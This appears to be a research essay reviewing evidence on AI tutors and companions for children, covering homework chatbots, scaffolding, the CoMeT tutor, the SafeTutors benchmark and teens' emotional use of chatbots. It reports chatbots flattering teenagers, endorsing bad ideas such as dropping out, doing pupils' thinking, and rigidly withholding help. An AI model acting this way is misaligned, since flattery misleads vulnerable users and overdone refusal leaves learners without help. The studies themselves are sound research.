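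Fan's paper helps sort this evidence by separating the condition researchers assign, such as access to a chatbot that gives hints, from how much of the thinking learners then do themselves. A pupil who clicks through hints without reading them may do less of the thinking than one who checks every line of a full solution.

In Turkey, researchers assigned classes to use a chatbot but did not tell any pupil to copy from it. The 17% loss is therefore the effect of offering GPT Base, and copying is the most likely explanation. The study in China was observational. None of the experiments that Fan reviewed randomised how much of the thinking people did, so the evidence is consistent with the claim that handing over the thinking causes the loss, but does not establish it.

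Contractor and Reyes's own trial has the same limit. They gave 211 American undergraduates, aged 20 on average, 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let a randomly chosen half use AI. That half scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI. A week later, the advantage was 3.9 points and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

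Students who let AI write for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 SD above the control group's. When everyone wrote again a week later without AI, that advantage was gone. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept most of their gain on the test. But the students chose how to use AI, and fewer than ten used it only to write their essays, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Contractor and Reyes built a mathematical model of why the same tool could help one student and not another. In the model, a student learns both by reading and by writing, and having to produce a good essay gives her a reason to work at both. AI can make her reading more productive, or it can write the essay:

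change in knowledge = gain from tutoring − learning lost because she no longer works towards the essay − part of the tutoring gain lost for the same reason

With every other quantity in the model set to 1, a student without AI acquires 5 units of knowledge. If AI doubles what she learns from each unit of reading effort and she still writes the essay herself, she acquires 11 units. If AI also writes the essay, she acquires 5, the same as without AI. If AI writes the essay but doesn't make her reading more productive, she acquires only 2. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but they show how a chatbot can be an excellent tutor and still leave a student knowing no more than she would have without it, if it also writes her essay.

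In a few trials, researchers have tried to change how learners use the same tool. In an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, summarised by Contractor and Reyes, secondary pupils who had to take notes while using AI later scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher than those who only used AI, a modest gain from a simple instruction. The experiment also came closer than most trials to testing the effect of pupils' own work, because the researchers gave them something to do. In another trial, however, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT led university students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

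### AI compared with human teaching

In Ying Xu's studies of AI reading partners, young children understood stories better when a smart speaker paused to ask them questions than when they only listened.

A reading partner of this kind adds work, because a child who would otherwise only listen has to think of an answer, whereas GPT Base removes work. Still, better understanding of a story that came with questions is a narrow result. Testing the children on a new story, read without pauses for questions, would show whether they had learned to follow stories better without help.

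*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi compared AI and human tutors with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or Google's LearnLM model, and a person checked each of the model's messages before the pupil saw it.

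| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on second try | First question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The right-hand column measures ability better, because pupils answered the new question before receiving any help with it. LearnLM's advantage over written hints shrank from about 28 percentage points to 10 on the new question, which means that much of the immediate success did not carry over. Its lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is uncertain, with a range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. Human tutors also changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often to adjust the pace for pupils who were losing patience. The trial therefore supports human tutors working with AI, but it cannot show how the same pupils would have done with LearnLM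 alone.

Among adults, some AI tutors have worked well without a person mediating. Kestin and colleagues tested a specially designed tutor in a first-year physics course at Harvard. According to Strömberg and colleagues, students learned more in less time with the tutor than in an active-learning class. These students were highly motivated and used a carefully made tool, advantages that a 13-year-old using a free chatbot for a worksheet due the next day doesn't have.

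*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary AI models with very little added instruction. The researchers recruited 2,383 students, mainly aged 18 to 23. Some spent an hour preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, with either one of 13 AI tutors or an expert human tutor on a video call, while a control group watched unrelated videos. Everyone then took a new test without help.

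Students with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than the control group, which is one or two extra correct answers out of 27. Their average gain was 0.6 points smaller than that of students with human tutors. The researchers defined equivalence as a difference of no more than about 4 points in either direction, and they could rule out a larger one. The two kinds of tutoring were also equivalent for the mathematical questions alone. The results did not establish equivalence for the verbal questions, where students with human tutors had the higher average.

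These students had volunteered to prepare for an exam, and they had no assignment that the AI tutor could finish for them. Under those conditions, an AI tutor can evidently teach about as well as a person for an hour. The Turkish pupils had practice problems that counted towards their grades, and many of them wanted the answers. Even if a model can explain fractions well, a 12-year-old may not ask it to.

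### Persistence, planning and asking for help

A test score leaves out much of what a child needs to work alone. She has to keep going when she is stuck, decide what to do first, notice her own mistakes and know when to ask for help. Preschoolers gave up sooner on a box that couldn't be opened after an adult had solved their puzzles for them, and an AI tutor might have a similar effect on schoolchildren.

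The most direct evidence comes from adults. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 people. AI improved participants' results while they had it. Afterwards they gave up more readily, and Fan reports that their unassisted performance was about 0.42 SD worse. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints, though participants had chosen which to ask for.

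Planning and self-checking may suffer too. Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) studied 117 university students who were writing and revising an essay. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what the students knew afterwards. Records of their work showed that those with ChatGPT monitored themselves less, which the researchers called metacognitive laziness. The researchers observed this while the students had ChatGPT, so it does not show that the students had lost the habit of checking their work.

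There is more evidence on how schoolchildren ask for help. Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages than those with GPT Base, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help with a step or offered their own attempt. Those with GPT Base mostly kept asking for the answer. In Sierra Leone, only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get a direct answer, according to Google, and Gemini gave direct solutions in about 2% of its messages. Pupils can evidently learn to ask better questions when a tutor does not give them solutions, or when a teacher is in the room.

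However, a pupil may ask for hints only because hints are all she can get. To show that she had become better at seeking help, she would have to ask for hints from a chatbot that would give her the answer, or from a teacher. Neither trial's main results cover this.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an online mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI system could not supply answers and instead prompted students to think about their strategy. The researchers conclude that AI used in this way "can support learning regulation rather than displace it". The programme combined AI with strict rules and a structured process, so the benefit cannot be attributed to the AI alone. The researchers want longer follow-up to see whether the benefit lasts.

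Applying the adult results to children is an inference, and it could overstate or understate the effect. Schools set closed-book exams, and teachers can notice when a pupil stops trying, which gives children some protection that adults working alone lack. But Fan distinguishes people who use AI to apply skills they already have from people who are still forming them. A university student who lets ChatGPT check one essay has already checked many others, while the girl with the fractions is only learning to ask herself whether 4/10 can be right. She may learn this more slowly if a tutor always asks first.

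## When a tutor should help, wait and withdraw

A tutor has to choose many times during one worksheet whether to help or wait. Psychologists have had a rule for this choice since the 1970s, and researchers are now trying to build it into AI tutors.

### The contingent shift rule

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term scaffolding to psychology. The study examined how an adult helped preschool children build a wooden pyramid that they could not build alone. According to *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), the tutor finds a task that is difficult but manageable, points out features the child has overlooked, clears away distractions, narrows the choices, reminds the child of the goal, keeps the child going and demonstrates steps. A father helping his daughter with 3/4 + 1/6 might cover the rest of the worksheet, point out that the bottom numbers differ,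 and work through 1/2 + 1/3 on scrap paper, leaving the original sum to her.

Under the *contingent shift rule*, a tutor should give more specific help after a child fails and less specific help after the child succeeds. Suppose the father asks, "What do you notice about the bottom numbers?" and his daughter shrugs. He should then be more specific, perhaps by telling her that quarters and sixths are pieces of different sizes. If she then finds twelfths, he should give less specific help with the next sum.

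Some children can tutor like this. Wood describes two six-year-olds who had to work out whether they could afford things in a pretend shop. The boy counted a 10-pence coin as one and concluded they could not buy an 18-pence eraser. The girl picked up the coin, told him it was 10, and counted on slowly through the pennies to 18. Then she stepped back and he did it himself. The next day he managed a range of similar tasks alone. The researchers had chosen children on the verge of understanding the idea. Most of the other young helpers were far less skilful.

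Wood says stepping back is hard because watching someone fail at something you can do makes you want to do it for them. He thinks resisting that urge is one reason teachers of young children are exhausted by the end of the day. An AI tutor can wait without getting tired, but it will wait only if its training or instructions make it do so.

A Canadian experiment tested the rule on schoolwork. The experimenter randomly assigned 40 children in fourth and fifth grade to one of four styles of tutoring in long division, or to none. One group always got a lot of help, one always got a moderate amount, one got help according to the contingent shift rule, and one got the least possible help at the start of every step, then more until the child succeeded. The children taught by the rule did best immediately afterwards and still did best a week and a month later, even on unfamiliar problems. By then,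 the other tutored children did not differ significantly from the untutored children. Each group had only about eight children, so the experiment needs repeating on a larger scale.

The rule covers how specific help should be, but not how often a tutor should offer it. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a classroom study by van de Pol and colleagues in which highly contingent support improved achievement only when teachers helped infrequently. Pupils may need time to try things out between pieces of well-judged help.

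### Too much help and too little

The psychologists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven coined the term *assistance dilemma* for the problem of deciding how much help to give. Both too much and too little help can impair learning, and the best amount depends on what the learner can do at that moment. A fixed setting, such as "always answer" or "only ask questions", therefore can't suit every child, or even the same child throughout an evening.

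Beginners generally need more explanation than advanced learners. A girl who does not know what the bottom number of a fraction means has to keep four separate numbers in mind while she looks for a method, which leaves little attention for learning one. With a worked example, she doesn't have to search. An older pupil sees 3/4 as a single familiar quantity and already has a method, so for him the same example is just unnecessary reading. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*, because help that benefits a beginner can hold back someone more advanced.

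Questions are of little use to a child who does not know what the possible answers are. In *MusicScaffold*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) watched 60 pupils aged 12 to 14 make music with commercial AI tools for four weeks. About 87% of the pupils' requests contained only emotion words such as "happy", sometimes with a simple modifier. In a questionnaire, 83% said they wanted richer music but did not know what else to change. Asking these pupils "What would you like to adjust?" would have helped them little. The researchers then built a tool that explained how key, tempo and choice of instrument can convey a feeling, and asked pupils why a given choice suited what they wanted to express. They report that it made pupils' requests more specific and improved their self-regulation and confidence. Their evidence came from creative tasks, logs, questionnaires and interviews, which are better suited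 to showing how pupils worked than what they could later do alone.

But more explanation is not always better for weaker learners. Hou and colleagues cite a study of school English classes by Myung and colleagues, in which step-by-step AI help made pupils more accurate during the lesson but left the less proficient ones dependent on it. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tran and colleagues found larger gains from slower, question-based AI tutoring in programming, particularly for students who knew less to begin with. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, weaker pupils gained much less than stronger ones from a chatbot that mostly asked questions. A beginner probably needs an explanation of what she cannot work out herself, and then as much practice as anyone else.

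Early struggle can also help. In research on *productive failure*, learners try a problem before being taught how to solve it, and sometimes understand the later lesson better. An attempt can show a girl what she doesn't know. If she has already noticed that her answer of 4/10 is smaller than the 3/4 she started with, she has a reason to listen when her father explains twelfths. Hou and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on a second step, in which a teacher compares the attempts with other cases or builds on them. Research on confusion shows a similar pattern. Confusion helps learning if it is resolved, but otherwise leads to frustration and giving up.

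### A ladder with an end

Hou and colleagues turned these ideas into an AI tutor called CoMeT, which teaches beginners to write short programs. Before a lesson, its designers divide each task into a few *decision points*, the choices that a correct solution depends on. In a program that calculates bus fares, one decision point is whether exactly 9:00 counts as peak time. CoMeT tracks which decisions are still open and how much help it is giving.

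The record of decisions changes only when the learner settles one:

open decisions now = open decisions before − decisions the learner has just settled

The amount of help follows a ladder with three rungs:

next rung = 1, if the learner took up the last help

next rung = current rung + 1, if the tutor helped and the learner did not take it up

next rung = current rung, otherwise

On rung 1, the tutor names one open decision and points to where the answer can be found. On rung 2, it asks again with a specific hint. On rung 3, it works through a smaller problem of the same kind and asks the learner to apply the idea to her own. If that fails too, the tutor gives the answer to that one decision, explains why, and returns to rung 1 for whatever is left. In some of the paper's prompts, the tutor gives the answer after two rounds, but the main design has three.

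Asking for help and demanding the answer count towards the same three rounds, so a learner cannot restart the count by rewording her request. If she asks something the tutor can simply answer, such as where to find the Run button, it answers and she stays on the same rung of the ladder.

The 12-year-old's problem can be put into CoMeT's form, although CoMeT does not teach fractions. Her three decisions are whether she can add the tops and the bottoms, which bottom number both fractions can share, and what the new top numbers are.

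| Turn | What the girl does | Took up the last help? | Rung | What the tutor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes 4/10 and asks for the right answer | No help yet | 1 | Asks whether adding tops and bottoms works, and points to her 4/10 beside the 3/4 she started with |
| 2 | Demands the answer | No | 2 | Asks again with a hint, to check whether 4/10 is more or less than 3/4 |
| 3 | Replies that it is less, so her method must be wrong | Yes | 1 | Asks which bottom number the fractions could share, and points to the 4 and 6 times tables |
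| 4 | Suggests 10 | No | 2 | Asks again with a hint that the number must be in both tables, and 10 is in neither |
| 5 | Says she doesn't know | No | 3 | Shows that 1/2 and 1/3 can both become sixths, because 6 is in the 2 and 3 times tables, and asks her to do the same for 4 and 6 |
| 6 | Suggests 18 | No | Concedes | Tells her to use 12, the first number in both tables, and leaves the rest to her |
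| 7 | Asks what happens to the 3 in 3/4 | New decision | 1 | Asks how many twelfths make 3/4, and points to how the 4 became 12 |
| 8 | Writes 9/12 + 2/12 = 11/12 | Yes | None | Stops, because no decisions are open |

She found her own mistake and worked out the top numbers, but the tutor chose the shared number, 12. Once CoMeT has told a learner what to decide, it never asks her about that decision again, on the grounds that she would see its questions as a ritual if she had to repeat what it had just told her. That is sensible within one sum, but if the child has to learn the method, the tutor would need to set another sum soon, such as 1/4 + 3/10, and see whether she can find the shared number herself.

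CoMeT also differs from the original contingent shift rule in dropping straight to rung 1, the least help, after a success, whereas the original rule reduces help only somewhat. A child who needed a worked example for one step would get only a pointer at the next. This resembles the least-help-first tutoring in the long-division experiment, where children learned less than with contingent tutoring and felt more negative about the lesson. Nobody has compared the two ways of withdrawing help in an AI tutor for children.

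### What the CoMeT trial measured

Hou and colleagues recruited adults, most in their early twenties, to write three short programs, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered every question and wrote code on request. Another only asked questions, unless the learner gave up or had been stuck for a set number of rounds. The third was CoMeT. All three ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the analysis covers the 131 people who finished all three tasks.

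| Measure | Answering tutor | Question-only tutor | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which it gave up the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked it to write the work | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Lines of code it wrote per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |

CoMeT revealed the full answer in about one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, and people found CoMeT less frustrating. But when they had to pick the most frustrating of the three tutors, 40 people chose CoMeT and 40 chose the question-only tutor, so this advantage was modest.

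For CoMeT and the question-only tutor, the figure of one in sixteen counts only sessions in which an emergency rule was triggered because the learner had given up or stayed stuck too long. CoMeT also wrote code whenever a learner had made the decisions. It wrote an average of 0.89 complete programs per session in the chat, about as many as the answering tutor's 0.84.

This division of work suits a programmer who needs to decide what a program should do. It suits the girl less well, because turning 3/4 into 9/12 is part of what she has to learn. A tutor's designers have to decide which parts of a school task are labour and which are the skill being taught. The answer changes with age, since a child who is still learning multiplication at eight will be using it as routine labour at sixteen.

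CoMeT also has to judge from text alone whether a learner has taken up its help. It first looks for expected phrases, then prompts the model for a one-word verdict, and if that is unclear, uses the length of the reply. Length was a poor guide. When a learner wrote about the wrong decision, CoMeT later had to concede 65% of the decisions still open, though this figure comes from only 20 decisions. The rate was 30% after a full explanation and 20% after a brief assurance that all was fine. Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should check whether a reply addresses the right decision, whatever its length.

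With children, a tutor should be slower to accept "it's fine". The measure shows whether CoMeT later had to give way, not whether the learner understood, and children can misjudge whether they have understood, as the Turkish pupils did. Giving the child a new sum to solve is a better check.

The trial is good evidence that a tutor can make adults decide for themselves while frustrating them less than a tutor that only asks questions. But it did not include children, and the analysis covered only people who had completed the tasks. Nobody took a later test without a tutor, so the trial did not measure lasting learning, and we don't know whether adults or anyone else learn more from this kind of tutor.

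### What withholding costs

A tutor that withholds answers can protect a pupil's practice only if she keeps using it, and at home she can open another chatbot. In a study by Kapoor and colleagues, cited by Hou and colleagues, half of the 885 students switched off the restrictions on their AI assistant. Westbye and colleagues studied school writing lessons in which some pupils had an agent that only asked questions. Those pupils did the minimum at first and eventually refused to take part.

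Eastwood and colleagues tested which kind of restriction students object to. They gave 132 American university students three programming tasks and one of four versions of an assistant. The assistant either gave short direct explanations or asked only questions (the *Socratic* style), and it either could or could not see the task and the student's code. No version was supposed to write a complete solution.

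| Assistant | Helped me complete the tasks, from 1 to 5 | Messages per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, sees the student's work | 4.27 | 4.1 |
| Direct, sees only the chat | 4.16 | 4.7 |
| Socratic, sees only the chat | 4.12 | 11.1 |
| Socratic, sees the student's work | 3.53 | 5.1 |

Students gave the lowest rating to the Socratic assistant that could see everything. People may tolerate questions from a helper who needs the information but resent them from one who can see the mistake and won't mention it, though the experiment did not test this. If so, a tutor that can see the girl's 4/10 would do better to tell her that something has gone wrong with the bottom numbers than to ask how she feels about her answer.

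A low rating does not necessarily mean poor learning. Nearly all the students solved all three problems, and the differences in stress, use of other chatbots and later understanding were not statistically significant, though they all pointed in the same direction. In the group with the lowest ratings, 23% of students turned to another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. That group also had the smallest share of students who could fully explain a bug they had fixed.

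These were university students near the end of a course, who could have managed with little help. A less confident child may be quicker to take repeated questions as a sign that she is failing.

### When a pupil stays stuck

Telling a model not to give answers does not teach it what to do when its questions don't help the student. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI tutors' replies at 150 moments when chemistry students were stuck. A model with no special instructions gave the answer 51% of the time. A model told to guide students without giving the answer asked a question every time and never offered a partial hint. A tutor with a detailed teaching plan varied its replies, mixing questions with hints, corrections and encouragement. This tutor used an older model than the others, but its longer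 instructions are the more likely reason for the variety.

The researchers also analysed 1,260 real sessions that undergraduates had with the detailed tutor. About 40% of students gave a fully correct answer on the turn after they first got stuck. Among those still stuck after six or more turns, fewer than 19% gave a fully correct answer on their next turn.

The tutor's planned questions worked best at the start. When the tutor responded to a student's first difficulty with one, the estimated chance of a correct next answer was 20 percentage points higher than when it did not. By the fourth turn this advantage had shrunk to 3 points, while the advantage of addressing the student's mistake directly had grown from 5 points to 12. After one planned question had failed, students answered correctly in 28% of cases when the tutor asked another and in 40% when it addressed the mistake.

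The tutor was instructed to give "increasingly specific, targeted hints" after errors, but it sometimes kept asking questions. A fifth of the sessions ended early because students kept returning to which concepts the problem involved and had not yet calculated anything. CoMeT's count of failed rounds is a more dependable way to adapt help than such an instruction, because a program keeps the count and tells the model which kind of help to give next.

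The researchers did not randomize the tutor's replies, so students who got a correction may have differed from those who got another question. Students who were still stuck after four turns were also a different group from those who had just run into trouble. Ahtisham and colleagues therefore treat stepped help as an idea to test in a trial. Stepped help is still consistent with the long-division experiment and with what a patient father would do if his child shrugged at his second question.

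### Children who need different help

The same level of help can benefit one child and hold another back. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 40 Chinese children aged 7 to 12 make up stories, once with an ordinary storyboard and once with an AI system. With the AI system, each child planned characters and scenes, then told the story in six parts. For each part, the child had to choose an AI-generated keyword from a set in which some were closely related to the story so far and others only distantly. The system then drew a comic-style picture of what the child had told.

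The gap in quality between weaker and stronger storytellers was 83.5% smaller with AI than with the storyboard. Weaker storytellers produced richer, more creative stories, but part of the narrowing came from stronger ones doing worse in some respects. A boy who already knows that his dragon will turn out to be the missing teacher doesn't need a keyword about the seaside, and he may lose track of his story if he has to fit it in. The AI helped less with coherence and structure, which still depended on how well the child told stories without it.

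Chance may have contributed too. Children who score very low or very high on one story tend to score closer to the average on another, whatever tool they use. The children also had help with their stories, so the study does not show that the weaker storytellers had become better at telling stories alone.

Age only roughly predicted what a child would want. Younger children more often picked distant keywords and older children more often picked close ones, but at every age some children welcomed a new idea while others wanted to stick to their plan. A tutor that sets its level of help by school year will therefore misjudge many children. It can learn more by letting a child begin and watching what she does, and by making its prompts easy to ignore.

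### Testing tutors for these faults

Most tests of AI models measure whether they solve problems correctly, but a model can get every fraction right while doing a child's homework for her. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tests for harm to learning instead. In one example, a pupil has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor suggests putting 2 into the equation to check. An unsafe tutor replies that x is 5 and writes out the solution, which is correct and clear but leaves the pupil nothing to do.

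The benchmark, SafeTutors, covers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and sorts harms into 11 types. They include doing the pupil's thinking, weakening her habit of checking her own work, discouraging her, pitching help at the wrong level and giving false information. The test works in four steps:

1. The researchers take an ordinary school problem and have an AI model add a request that invites one type of harm, such as a plea for a shortcut.
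2. They put the request to the model under test, either as a single message (3,135 cases) or as a conversation in which the pupil presses harder over five to eight turns (2,820 cases).
3. Three other AI models judge whether the reply is harmful, and the majority decides.
4. The harm rate is the number of harmful replies divided by all replies.

Two doctoral students with teaching experience checked a sample, and their labels showed substantial agreement.

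All 11 models did badly. The table gives average harm rates for some of the types.

| Type of harm | Single message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the pupil's thinking (mathematics) | 72.6% | 87.3% |
| Unhealthy reliance on the tutor (all subjects) | 17.7% | 77.8% |
| False or misleading information (all subjects) | 60.5% | 11.9% |

The largest rise was in what Hazra and colleagues call pedagogical relationship risk, which covers too much trust in the AI's authority, dependence on it and emotional attachment to it. A check of single replies would have missed most of this. False information became much rarer in the longer conversations, so a model can become more accurate and a worse tutor at the same time. Larger models were not much safer. In single messages, the largest of four related Qwen models had a lower harm rate than the smallest in 17 of 33 comparisons and a higher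 one in 14. Almost none of the models challenged pupils to think further.

These rates do not show how often an ordinary child would get such replies, because the researchers wrote the requests to provoke them. The longer conversations also applied more pressure, so length alone may not explain the rise. Ten of the models were open-weight systems that are now well behind the best, and the eleventh was the small GPT-5-mini, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. They do show that a model's skill at physics does not predict how it teaches.

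SafeTutors also tests mainly one side of the assistance dilemma, because its pupils mostly ask for too much help. A tutor that answered everything with a question might do well on many of its cases, but then drive real pupils to give up by the fourth turn. A fuller test would add pupils who have honestly tried three times and are still stuck, and mark a tutor down for asking them the same question again.

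### Rules for tutors

Much of this evidence comes from students over 18, and no study has compared three rounds of help with two or five. For children, these rules are reasonable starting points that a maker should test:

1. Let a child try first if she has some way to begin. If she doesn't know what the bottom number means, explain it and show an example before asking her anything.
2. Leave her alone while she is working, since parents who direct a child already at work tend to have children who regulate themselves less well.
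3. When a hint fails, make the next one more specific. Rewording the same question is not more help.
4. If the tutor can see her mistake, it should tell her where to look.
5. After about three failed rounds, give her the one step she is stuck on, with the reason, and leave her the rest. Set a similar problem soon afterwards to see whether she can now do that step.
6. When she succeeds, give less help with the next step, but don't drop at once from a worked example to a bare question.
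7. Let a child who has a workable plan of her own ignore the prompts.
8. Keep the count of failed rounds in the software, because a model that has merely been told to adapt may not do it.

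## AI companions, emotional support and personal decisions

It is hard to tell whether an AI companion has helped a teenager deal with a falling-out or has dealt with it for him, because a quarrel between friends can't be marked like a worksheet. The evidence is also thinner than for tutors. Most of it comes from surveys and users' online posts about themselves, and the relevant experiments mostly involved adults, including students.

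### How many young people use AI this way

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 between May and August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*. A third had used AI as a companion, and most of them also had a close friend they saw in person, as did 93% of the whole sample. Even if everyone without such a friend used a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users. Gault reports that almost half of the Australians who had a companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles.

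Two other surveys included younger children and asked about emotional support. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) report that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, up from 13.1% in their previous survey. Use was much more common at ages 18 to 21 than at 12 to 14. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 21% of 39,761 Ontario pupils surveyed in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages 9 to 18, had asked AI for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships.

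Many more teenagers have tried an AI companion than use one for support. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, according to the children's mental-health organisation CHC. School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health* reports that 12% in the same survey said they used one for emotional or mental-health support.

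Adults often do not know when young people ask AI chatbots for mental-health advice. Among young Americans who had done so, 63% had told nobody. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) adds that 28% had told friends and 16% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These percentages come from only about 200 people, and 42% of those invited to the survey did not complete it.

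### Why the link with distress does not show harm

In the Ontario study, 57.7% of the pupils who used AI for emotional support had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. "Serious" meant a score above a set threshold on a questionnaire in which pupils reported their own symptoms of anxiety and low mood. *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben* (Horváth, 2026), a Hungarian article on children and chatbots, reports that researchers had checked this threshold against diagnostic interviews. A score above it is a warning sign but not a diagnosis.

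Using AI for comfort might make children more distressed, or distressed children might be more likely to look for comfort. Another factor, such as bullying, might both upset a child and leave her with nobody to talk to. The researchers surveyed each pupil only once, so they cannot separate these explanations. They suspect most of these children were struggling before they turned to AI.

Serious problems were 98% more common among pupils who used AI for emotional support, but only 26% more common after the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, feeling unimportant to others and use of AI for schoolwork. Something the survey did not measure could still explain the remaining difference. The adjustment could also hide some harm. If chatbots made children lonelier, and loneliness then made them distressed, adjusting for loneliness would remove part of the chatbots' effect.

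Looking for children who use AI for emotional support is also an unreliable way to find those who need help. Based on the percentages, about 4,900 pupils with serious problems had used AI for support and about 9,200 had not. A school that approached only the users would miss almost two-thirds of these pupils.

Loneliness raises the same problem. Young people with AI companions were lonelier in the Gallup survey, but it also questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether companions make young people lonelier or lonelier young people turn to companions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues, who found that chatbot use and loneliness each increased the other. If that holds for children, a lonely child could get into a cycle of using chatbots more and becoming lonelier. Maheux, who warned that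 makers design chatbots to agree, wants researchers to follow children over time and combine records of their behaviour with what they report, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026).

### Deciding for the child

If a companion tells the 15-year-old to end his friendship, he does not have to imagine why his friend passed on the secret or compare what he would lose with what he would keep. He needs practice at both, because advice about this friend won't help him with another friend or a different quarrel.

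The Belgian study of adolescents and their parents suggested that asking for advice does not itself weaken autonomy. The risk comes when an AI gives a verdict without reasons, because the child can only accept or reject it. Younger children may be especially likely to accept it, given how readily they conformed to robots.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 31% of the adult companion users it surveyed had consulted a bot about major family matters, such as whether to have children, and 11% about how to vote. In the centre's *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 39% of adult chatbot users felt they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

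Teenagers also bring serious questions to AI. About a third of the companion users in the Common Sense survey had discussed an important matter with AI instead of a person, and most of Gallup's respondents had asked AI for advice. These figures do not show how many young people did what the AI suggested, or whether those who asked became worse at deciding.

Researchers could test how AI companions affect teenagers' decision-making much as they tested AI mathematics tutors in Turkey. They could randomly assign teenagers to a companion that tells them what to do or one that helps them compare options, and then give everyone a new dilemma without AI. A teenager who has learned to decide should be able to name several options, explain how the other person might see the matter, and say what would change their mind.

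### Agreeing with whatever the child says

A child learns little from the agreement of a companion that agrees with almost everything he says. Suppose a boy thinks there is an even chance that ending a friendship is right. His sister agrees with him 80% of the time when he is right and 20% of the time when he is wrong, so her agreement should raise his confidence from 50% to 80%. If an AI companion agrees 95% of the time when he is right and 90% of the time when he is wrong, its agreement should raise his confidence only to about 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). If he gives the companion's agreement as much weight as his sister's, he will be far too confident.

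He also tells the companion only what he knows. Perhaps his friend passed on the secret because he was worried and wanted help. A companion that accepts the boy's account will never raise that possibility, and each sympathetic reply may make him more certain of his first impression.

In Clark's test with an invented teenager, chatbots supported some bad ideas more often than others. Children and Screens reports that four of the ten supported dropping out of high school and three supported dating an older teacher, while far more supported spending a month alone in a bedroom. Perhaps a month alone is easier to mistake for rest. The test covered one psychiatrist's prompts to the chatbots available by the end of 2025, so it cannot give a rate for today's models. Because no real teenager took part, it also cannot show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

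Children's satisfaction is a poor way to tell whether a chatbot is flattering them, because a reply that tells a child they are right will probably please them more than one that makes them reconsider. Of the young Americans who had asked chatbots for mental-health advice, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful, but RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the advice.

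Flattery may also change what young people expect from other people. Maheux warns that they may come to expect friends and parents never to disagree with them. Clark adds that an AI companion has no needs, so a child gets no practice at supporting it in return. These are clinical and theoretical concerns, not measured effects. Children who like being agreed with also deserve sympathy. A researcher on young people's relationships, quoted by KEYT, thinks many of them do not feel free to be themselves around their peers. If so, telling them that the chatbot is only being agreeable will not remove the reason they use it.

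### Soothing every upset

Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026), two psychologists and a child psychiatrist, imagine a typical case in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*. A girl lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a friend. She tells a chatbot that she is too stressed to sleep, and after talking for 20 minutes she is calm enough to fall asleep.

Whether this helps her cope next time depends on what the chatbot did in those 20 minutes. If it asked her to write down the worry and choose a time to deal with it, she could do the same tomorrow without the chatbot. If it only assured her that everything would be fine, she may need to hear that again the next time she worries. She can also learn to avoid the friend if talking to the chatbot brings relief. Maheux describes a loop in which a teenager feels anxious with people, turns to a chatbot instead, and becomes more anxious because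 she never finds out that she could have managed.

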